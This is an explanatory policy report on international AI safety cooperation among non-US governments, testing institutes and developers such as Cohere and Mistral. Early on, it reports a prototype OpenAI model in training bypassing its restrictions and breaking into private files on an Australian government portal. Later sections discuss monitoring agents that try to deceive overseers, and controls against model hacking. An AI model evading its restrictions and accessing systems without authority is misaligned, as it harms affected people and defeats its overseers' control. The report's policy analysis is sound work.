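# International cooperation on AI safety among developers and governments outside the United States

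## What the cooperation consists of and who takes part

Governments, public testing bodies and AI companies cooperate internationally on AI safety to find out what the most capable AI systems can do and to prevent or contain serious harm from them. US companies make most of these systems. The other participants are mainly governments allied with the United States and a few developers based elsewhere, such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France. The governments include Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the European Union also takes part as a body. China has strong developers and joins some of the diplomacy, but it does not belong to the network in which the testing bodies meet.

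A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model writes software, translates, answers questions about chemistry and, increasingly, works as an agent that takes a goal and carries out a long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. These can differ. For example, a model may be able to break into a server and never try it in ordinary use, but still do it for someone who words the request cleverly.

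In this field, an institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists the Australian institute's tasks as evaluating new capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. Most other institutes do broadly the same work. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or contributes to, harm above a threshold set in a law or code. Governments are chiefly concerned about cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, where a system acts outside the authority of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it.

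### Why a foreign model is a domestic matter

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) pointed out that a company can train a model in one country and deploy it in another, and the damage can occur in a third. A model can also cause damage before it is deployed. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model that was still in training bypassed its restrictions and broke into a section of private files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the Australian government in September by writing to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

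Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct consequences of the breach as minor. The model was a prototype, so a rule that covered only AI products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. A government whose rules don't cover a foreign company's model depends on what the company chooses to tell it, or on what another government passes on.

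### Access, tests, reports and a channel

Any cooperation has to start with access to the model, which the developer normally controls because it keeps the trained parameters on its own servers. Anyone can examine a released product through its public interface, but testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires either the company's consent or a law. Australia has so far relied on consent. *AI safety science*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. Charlton, the minister, said in a July 2026 speech that the institute was already "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". Four months later his government proposed to make independent evaluation compulsory.

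The institutes are also working toward a common way to test models. Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, because scores depend on the settings, the scoring rules, and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that the test does not understate it. Without agreement on these, British results are of limited use in Japan, and there is little basis for mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's test results as its own. The institutes completed their first joint guidance on the subject in July 2026.

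Tests will miss some problems, and others start before any outside tester has seen the model, as in the Australian case. Someone therefore has to report what goes wrong, either because the law requires it or as a voluntary practice. A voluntary practice is easier to set up, but it tends to be least reliable when the news would embarrass the company that has to report it.

Finally, the people involved need a channel for sharing sensitive information. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the Canadian institute's case for openness about evaluations, with some exceptions. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold test material on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as details of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards).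 That seems right for the public. But a second institute may need exactly the withheld details to repeat the test, and a government under attack needs them within hours, so an inbox that staff check once a day is not enough for either.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The diplomatic side began in November 2023, when the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the risks of frontier AI are international and call for cooperation. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and a smaller group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

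Some of the cooperation was bilateral. Before the Canadian institute opened, Canadian and UK ministers promised to exchange staff, share expertise on testing and pool computing power. The UK institute would also share its priority access to a national computing facility for joint research, according to the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* from ISED, Canada's industry department. These promises are modest, but they would provide seconded staff and computing time, which new testing bodies are short of.

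The wider group met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reported that the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting jointly and that the United States was the network's first chair. The members signed a joint statement on AI safety and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. Of that, $3.8 million was to come from the US Agency for International Development, which the next administration closed.

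They also presented a first pilot joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes up things that are not in the material it was given. It did not cover weapons or cyberattacks. Access was not a problem because Llama was an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The pilot was a sensible rehearsal, but it could not show whether ten governments could test a closed model together.

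The politics had changed by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where Canada signed a joint statement calling for inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that US Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that "excessive" regulation would kill a transformative sector. The missing signatures do not show that either country had rejected all cooperation on AI. In Paris, Canada also signed a binding AI treaty, which the UK and the US, then under President Biden, had signed the previous September. The UK later took the leading administrative role in the Network.

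The vocabulary did shift in 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shamir and Khullar attribute both changes to a wider turn among governments from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. They found the same turn at the G7 summit in Alberta that June, where the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about prosperity. Bilateral work continued even there, with Canada and the UK announcing a partnership between their institutes and a memorandum with Cohere.

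The Network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust the foundation of progress, and the announcement links public trust to adoption, jobs and growth. It uses the word "safety" only when giving the old name.

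This is a weak explanation, because a network of safety institutes could have studied measurement just as well and was already doing so. The order of events suggests that the name changed because two founding members, including the former chair, no longer had a body called a "safety institute". The new name was acceptable to the US government, whatever its motives for staying. It also implies a narrower commitment, since measurement can establish what a model is able to do, but each government then decides how much risk to accept and what a developer must do about it.

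The network's technical work has continued with little apparent practical loss, although the United States, its largest member, changed its mind about what the subject should be called. India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and AISI published a list of open questions in evaluation the same month. Network members met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to work on some of those questions. At that point AISI still listed all ten members, including the United States, and named agent testing as a priority for the next round of guidance.

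### The public bodies and their powers

The institutes differ greatly in size, and the British one has a much larger budget than the American one, even though more of the companies are in the US. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, gave the UK figure as $120 million a year without naming the currency. If she meant Australian dollars, which is plausible for an Australian reporter, the two estimates roughly agree.

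The funding gap between institutes is set to widen. The UK government announced an extra £120 million for its institute in October 2026, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the spending. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget confirmed the sum and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. Australia's funding is near the low end. Dudley-Nicholson reported $29.9 million over four years for its institute, including $3.5 million for the current financial year.

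| Jurisdiction | Body | Home and money | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Science and technology department; roughly US$80 million a year, with £120 million more announced | No, it asks |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Industry department; $50 million over five years (Dudley-Nicholson) | No, it asks |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
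| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | A grouping of existing state bodies | No, it asks |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No, it asks |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | No, it asks |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No, it asks |
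| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department; $29.9 million over four years | No; the government has proposed a law |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); US$10 million a year | No, it asks |

Unlike the other bodies, the AI Office is a supervisor as well as a laboratory. It oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model and impose fines. France's institute has no such powers, but a developer that sells in France is still subject to the EU's. The institutes in Japan, Singapore and South Korea began as centres for research and testing. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that makes voluntary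 agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The centre took its present name, its third, in the autumn of 2026.

Australia may be the next country to move from voluntary cooperation to legal requirements. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The institute would keep its technical role by carrying out the independent assessments, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, cautions that there is no draft law, no starting date and no threshold for deciding which models count. Until those exist, the Australian institute, like the Canadian one, can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees.

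A government needs some legal power to demand access to AI models and some staff who can draw out the models' full abilities. Without such staff, a regulator will learn little from the models it obtains. An institute that has the staff but no legal powers may learn a great deal, but only as long as companies find the arrangement useful.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, which they can use even when they disagree about policy. It grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Independent experts write it, and participating governments have representatives on its advisory panel. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety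 report 2025* (2025) names Australia's panel member for the first edition and describes the report's purpose as providing scientific information to support policymaking.

The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how well the known safeguards work. Officials in Ottawa and Canberra can use it to start from the same summary of what researchers know and where they disagree. It does not recommend policies, certify any model as safe or oblige governments to act on its findings. Because it is yearly and new models arrive every few weeks, it cannot serve as a warning system.

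The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers mandated by a resolution of all 193 member states, also released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) complained that the UK-funded safety report, a Singapore document on research priorities and a forthcoming report from the Global South have been "largely moving in isolation". Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, wants to tie the Network's institutes to the UN panel so that more countries have a say in what evaluators measure and how. That would address a weakness of the Network, which has no members from Latin America and only one, Kenya, from Africa. It would also bring in many more governments, which is a risk when the information to be shared includes how to get a weapon design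 out of a chatbot.

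## Developers in Canada, Europe and Japan

Few companies outside the United States and China train large general-purpose models. The best known are Cohere in Toronto and Mistral AI in Paris, both of which sell mainly to businesses and governments. Other firms build more specialised systems. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is developing a different kind of AI that could supervise other AI systems.

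### What they build and what they have promised

Cohere was founded in 2019. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Companies use Cohere's models to search internal documents, summarise contracts and write code. Many run the models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see how they are used. In April 2026, Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. In May, it released its most capable model with open weights, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*.

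Mistral's main model is Mistral Large 4, which came out as a preview on 6 October 2026 and as an open-weight model on 29 October. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on any one piece of text. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Anyone may download, modify and use the weights commercially, but according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a company needs a separate licence to sell the model as a service.

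Black Forest Labs in Germany makes image generators and releases some of their weights. Domyn, an Italian company formerly called iGenius, builds language models for banks and other regulated businesses. Sakana AI in Tokyo is known mostly for research on combining existing models and on automating scientific work. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also train large models.

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes LawZero's project, Scientist AI, as a system that would monitor AI agents and limit what they do. Scientist AI is supposed to give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. It is a research programme, so there is no finished model to compare with the other models.

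At the Seoul summit in 2024, Cohere, Mistral, Naver and G42 joined the larger US companies in promising to publish safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers that had published frameworks by March 2025.

| Developer | Open weights? | Framework on METR's 2025 list? | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice |
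|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes, for its top model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | Yes, for its top model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | Some models | No | No | Yes |
| Domyn (Italy) | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | Some models | No | No | No |
| Naver (South Korea) | Some models | Yes | Yes | No |
| G42 (UAE) | Some models | Yes | Yes | No |

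The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they meet the AI Act. When it opened for signature in August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed early and Meta had refused. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. An April copy of the list had 28 names, and those missing by September were little-known firms.

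Signing the Code commits some of these companies to much less than it does others. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models that the law treats as posing a "systemic risk". Black Forest Labs can therefore follow the Code in full without testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Whether the safety and security chapter applies to Mistral depends on how much computation the company used to train Large 4.

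Cohere also has memorandums of understanding with Canada and the UK. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services, training, defence and AI security. The work "may include" research with AISI, and the memorandum is not legally binding. Cohere promises its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, but does not promise to let AISI test a model before release.

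### How far behind the frontier they are

Mistral has the stronger claim to be close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led version 4.3 of the index with 58, while two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, ranked Mistral's model fifth among open-weight models. If Lautier used the same version of the index, Large 4 probably scored below 44, at least 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

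Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model. If so, Cohere's open-weight flagship is further back.

The gap is smaller in programming. Lautier reports that Large 4 reached 48% on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, one point behind GLM-5.3. In blind coding tests it lost only to Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. That report relies on Mistral's account, and companies choose which comparisons to publish. Gerke observed in *Large 4* that at the preview stage Mistral avoided charts comparing the model with American competitors.

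Mistral's preview model scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model must complete by typing commands. Three more weeks of training raised the score to 41%. An institute that did its pre-release testing only on the preview would have badly underestimated the model Mistral released at the end of the month.

### The EU's 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions and multiplications). The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may decide that a model below the threshold does. The amount of computation is a rough measure of danger, but a company knows it before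 it knows what the model can do.

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, every active parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

Gerke gave 49 billion active parameters for the preview of Large 4:

- 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations per token
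- 10²⁵ ÷ 294 billion = about 34 trillion tokens

With the 52 billion active parameters that Mistral now gives, the model would reach the threshold at about 32 trillion training tokens. Counting all 1.05 trillion parameters would wrongly lower that to 1.6 trillion tokens, because most of the network is idle for any given token. This design lets a company build a very large model and train it on more data before reaching the threshold. Mistral Medium 3.5, which LabIndex describes as having 128 billion parameters that all work on every token, would cross it at about 13 trillion tokens.

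Mistral has not said how many tokens it used to train Large 4. For comparison, DeepSeek reported using about 15 trillion for V3, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. A token count in that range could put Large 4 on either side of the threshold.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the whole cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days. The final three weeks of training would add to the total, although reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, usually uses the chips less efficiently.

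Large 4 probably crossed the threshold, since training a company's largest model usually takes longer than a month. But Mistral has not disclosed how long the run lasted, and news.at found no statement of the model's classification in the company's documents. The AI Act exempts some freely licensed models from part of its rules, but not those with systemic risk.

It is less clear whether its predecessor, Large 3, reached the threshold. Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 older Nvidia H200 chips, which would have needed about three months to reach the threshold on the same assumptions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies the model simply as a "General Purpose AI Model".

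California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar criteria. Mistral's Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, would have needed about 320 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken ten months on the company's entire cluster. These duties therefore probably don't apply to Mistral, whatever its revenue.

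Cohere probably does too, for now. But *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the Saudi company Humain will reserve at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere by late 2027. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that could power about 25,000 chips of the kind Mistral used. They could perform 10²⁵ operations in under a week and 10²⁶ in about seven weeks. If Cohere used the site for one large training run, it would exceed the computation limit in both state laws, and only the revenue test would remain.

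### Public money and its conditions

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. The investment was part of a round in which the company hoped to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of nearly C$36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. The German retail group Schwarz, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, was leading the round, and Nvidia was also investing.

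Canada will pay Cohere in stages, and the company will report regularly. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* says that Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, put at least C$1.7 billion into computing infrastructure by 2030, and remain incorporated and headquartered in the country. It must also support research partnerships and students, and continue working with the Canadian institute.

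That last condition is the only one about safety, and it is the weakest. The published terms include figures for jobs and infrastructure but do not specify which models the institute may see, or when. AI Minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit that "jobs and revenue targets are key" to the stages of payment. The rest of the commercial terms are secret. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon argued that disclosure would weaken Canada's negotiating position in other investments, and that the stake gives the country "a seat at the table". BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports criticism of the opaque terms.

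Canada can easily defend keeping the share price secret, but its silence about model access is harder to justify because the government now has a conflict of interest. It will own part of Cohere, buy its products, and run the institute that evaluates models, so a bad test result could reduce the value of a public investment. Publishing the institute's results on Cohere, or asking AISI to repeat the tests, would be a simple way to address the conflict.

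Canada had already finalised up to C$240 million in funding in March 2025 for a C$725 million project to give Cohere more computing power in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025).

LawZero's funding has a clearer safety purpose. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the non-profit. LawZero (2026) said it would hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. These plans benefit both funders but include no test that Scientist AI has to pass. The governments could ask for regular experiments on whether the system catches misbehaving agents, including agents that try to deceive it, though a deadline for a working product might be unwise for basic research.

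LawZero has said that its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure. A large grant from two governments tests that claim, especially when both governments want national AI industries as well as safer AI.

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Germany Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a platform for working with trusted partners to build AI capacity and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The accompanying declaration covers computing infrastructure, research and training, and names LawZero as a possible partner.

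Norway and Finland have each discussed joining the Alliance. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, Canada and Norway say they will explore work on frontier models with safety as a founding design principle. Canada's own strategy, described in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), is more commercial and treats the Alliance as a way to attract investment and open markets for Canadian firms. The strategy deals with testing separately, by expanding the Canadian institute. So the Alliance may eventually give its members models and computing power that they control, but it does not give them a way to test models developed by others.

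### Whether trailing developers matter for safety

New dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models, so a company far behind can study them only after the leaders have encountered them. The prototype that broke into Australia's health statistics portal, for example, belonged to OpenAI. This is a good reason not to rely on Cohere or Mistral for early warning. These firms still matter for safety, because the damage a model can do depends on who can get access to it and what safeguards are running, as well as on its abilities.

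Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on an Artificial Analysis test of how well models find, reproduce and safely repair software vulnerabilities. The company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, and warns that the safeguards on its own service do not automatically carry over when someone runs the weights elsewhere. A compressed version needs only four data-centre chips, which a criminal group could rent. Mistral cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it cannot cut off an abuser as OpenAI can by closing an account.

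Open weights also help people trying to prevent harm. An institute can examine Large 4 without asking Mistral's permission, remove its safeguards and retrain it to see what an attacker could achieve. It can also give the same model to an institute in another country, which makes it much easier to work out why their results differ. According to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is already testing open and closed models. Testing Large 4 gives European testers practice on a large modern system, though it doesn't show what a stronger closed model can do.

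Cohere matters more because customers use its models in private deployments, where the company relies on them to watch for misuse. When the customer is a government department, officials may be the only people able to notice that something has gone wrong. Governments therefore have a reason to require logging and incident reporting in their contracts, and as paying customers they have the power to do so.

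These companies also employ people who know how to train large models, a skill that many institutes lack. They could be useful testers of US systems, but not neutral ones, since Mistral, for example, would benefit commercially from a damaging report on OpenAI. A better contribution would be tools that others can check, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that Mistral released in August 2026 to detect unsafe material. LawZero has fewer commercial conflicts of interest, but it has yet to show that its approach works.

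Smaller developers also help to write the rules. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* says the company contributed to the Code of Practice at the AI Office's invitation. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, now discusses how to apply the Code. Cohere works with several industry bodies on security standards, and both Cohere and Mistral have backed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has objected to relaxing US antitrust law so that the leading laboratories can coordinate. Including smaller developers makes it harder for those laboratories to write rules that suit only themselves, but it does not guarantee stricter rules. In 2023 both Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued against strict obligations for general-purpose models in the AI Act.

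### The quality of their own safety work

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the companies themselves. Cohere has the more detailed public framework, which describes security controls, attempts by staff and outsiders to make models misbehave, and attacks by independent testers on the software that contains the models (Cohere, 2025). Cohere's chief scientist decides whether a model is ready for customers.

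Cohere's framework is much weaker on severe risks. The Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds at which such risks become intolerable. Cohere sets none for weapons or autonomous behaviour, and says it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It argued that research on biological risks often failed to compare chatbots with other sources of information, such as the internet. That was a fair criticism in February 2025. But AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, so autonomous hacking now meets Cohere's standard for a risk worth testing for.

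Cohere considers a model acceptable for release if tests show no significant regression from the previous version. This rule catches a new model that has become more biased or easier to manipulate, but it could miss one that refuses as many harmful requests as before and is far better at hacking when it complies, because greater ability does not count as a regression.

Cohere's framework also rates the likelihood that someone will use a model to write malware as low, because businesses control what their employees do. Cohere acknowledges in the framework that the risks of a consumer chatbot would be different. It has since released the weights of its best model publicly, so that reasoning does not hold for people outside its business customers.

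Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests on average across three public tests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. Gerke notes that the model is also meant to refuse legitimate security work less often than closed models do. Both would be useful if independent testers confirmed them. But the refusal rate applies to the model as released, and someone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

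Outsiders can check little else. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found that the previous model's weights were available but found no information on its pretraining data. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a technical description of the same model, lists the training and testing data as undisclosed. An institute can work around some of this by testing the weights itself, but it cannot learn from them whether Mistral removed dangerous material before training, or what it removed.

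## What US policy asks for and permits

The companies that build the strongest models answer to US law first, so when a foreign government wants access, test results or a warning from them, its requests have to be compatible with what the US government wants. By December 2026, the federal government wanted much more information from these companies than it had a year earlier. It still asked for nearly all of it on a voluntary basis, and it disliked other governments making legal demands of the companies.

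### The AI Action Plan and its aims abroad

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial plain-text copy, notes that the plan applies mainly to government agencies rather than companies. Much of the plan concerns domestic matters, such as loosening regulation and speeding up permits for data centres. In the international part, the administration tells agencies to export American AI to allies as a full package of chips, models, software and standards, and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

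The administration also complains in the plan that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 have proposed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. This is awkward for allies, because the G7 adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 with American support.

These aims allow cooperation on safety. The plan also calls for the US government to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and allies can help with that. A joint test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen fits American policy well, but a foreign law requiring OpenAI to submit to the same test does not.

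### The US centre

The US centre made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. He also directed it to write guidelines, help companies develop voluntary standards, and focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

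Under its mandate, published by NIST, the centre also assesses Chinese and other rival systems, including for hidden backdoors. It represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and works with NIST staff to secure American "dominance" of international standards.

The American evaluators who meet their British and Canadian colleagues in the Network therefore work for a body that is supposed to argue against some laws those countries might pass. This role need not interfere with a discussion of how to score a test. It creates more difficulty for the EU's AI Office, which is the regulator most likely to make demands of an American company.

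NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the centre takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests in it. Because Washington states this aim openly, the other members can at least plan around it. Agreed methods for automated tests serve that aim, and NIST was pleased that the Network's first consensus reflected much of the centre's own work.

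In May 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

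The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI's national security risks. NIST renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

The US government thus has the kind of access most institutes abroad want. But NIST mentions no role for foreign testers in these agreements, and officials can't easily share classified results with, say, a university-based institute in Singapore. An ally might learn that an American evaluation took place without learning the results. The centre does work with foreign partners in other ways, and NIST has reported joint work with the UK institute.

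### Early access for the security agencies

In June 2026, President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role in testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs them to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

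All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls the arrangement an expansion of voluntary oversight. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

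The order does not mention allied governments. AISI could presumably count as a trusted partner, since the order does not restrict the term to Americans. But the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which a foreign bank or power company might fit better than an institute that wants to test for loss of control. Even if AISI qualified, it might get access up to 30 days after the US government.

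### From AI to "super intelligence"

The centre took the name CAISSI after Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers official correspondence, public communications, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Existing statutes therefore keep the old term. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had the new name by 30 September, although its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

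The change makes joint documents harder to draft, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, while an Air Force command now uses "super intelligence" for the ordinary data tools it gives its staff. Trump also asked for a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. In any text they agree with Washington, allies would be wise to describe systems by capability or training computation, whatever the systems are called.

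### The White House Accord

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to testing by the US centre, did not sign.

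Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** The team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
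- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The controls apply during training, so they would cover a case like the Australian one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the controls have no legal force. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law over time.

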